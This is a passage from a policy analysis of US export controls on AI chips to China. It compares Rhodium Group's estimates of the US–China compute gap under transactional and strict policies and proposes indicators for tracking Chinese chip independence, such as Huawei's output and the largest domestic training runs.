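That also weakens Nvidia's case, because sales cannot preserve dependence if the Chinese government blocks them. IFP was probably right about demand among Chinese companies, though. They still rent Nvidia chips abroad, and smugglers still find buyers. The government seems willing to accept a shortage that many of its companies would rather avoid.

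### The same gap with different degrees of dependence

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares two US policies. Under the "transactional" one, Chinese companies could rent US chips through large American cloud providers. Under the strict one, the US would enforce its limits on remote access, stop smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. The table shows the 2030 gap under each policy, as US computing power divided by all computing power available to Chinese companies.

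| US policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 17 times | 5 times |

If the strict policy has no effect on Chinese production, it widens the gap whether that production grows slowly or quickly. But if its critics are right that strict controls make Chinese production grow quickly, the choice is between a transactional policy with slow growth and a strict one with fast growth. The gap in 2030 is fivefold in both cases, even though China would be far less dependent on the US under the strict policy.

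The timing would still differ. Rhodium Group estimates that the gap in 2027 would be 12-fold under the strict policy and sevenfold under the transactional one. Someone who expects the next few years of AI development to be decisive could therefore support strict controls even if they help Huawei later, while someone who cares more about the 2030s might reasonably prefer the transactional policy.

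On current evidence, export controls on finished chips speed up Chinese software development more than chip manufacturing, because extra customers do not give Huawei more memory or equipment. The argument that selling foreign chips to China would slow Huawei will get stronger if Chinese factories can eventually make more chips than local buyers want.

### Better indicators of independence

Absolute amounts of domestic compute are more useful for tracking independence than the domestic share, which can rise simply because imports fall. It is also necessary to measure how much the chips are used, since a chip that no laboratory can train on does little to replace Nvidia's.

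| Indicator | Latest evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly output with Chinese logic and memory | At most 500,000 H100e from Huawei in 2026 | Origin of the 950PR's memory |
| The same output relative to Nvidia's | About 2% | Both figures are forecasts |
| Largest training run on Chinese chips | About 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations (LongCat), or 40% of the estimate for Kimi K3 | Nobody has verified the run |
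| Part of each laboratory's tokens that Chinese chips process | DeepSeek reports large volumes but no percentage | Companies rarely publish it |
| Factory capacity that China could add without foreign machines | No reliable estimate | Needs data on each type of machine |

Epoch AI has also estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. It traced chips through tables of what each industry buys from others, then modelled events such as a disruption in Taiwan. The estimate covers all chips, so it is a poor guide to AI alone, but repeating it every few years would show whether China's wider economy was becoming less dependent.

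The most useful check for AI chips, and one of the cheapest, would be to take apart a few 950PRs from different production dates. This could show who made their memory, and therefore whether Chinese suppliers can support 57% of Huawei's 2026 output or only 14%.
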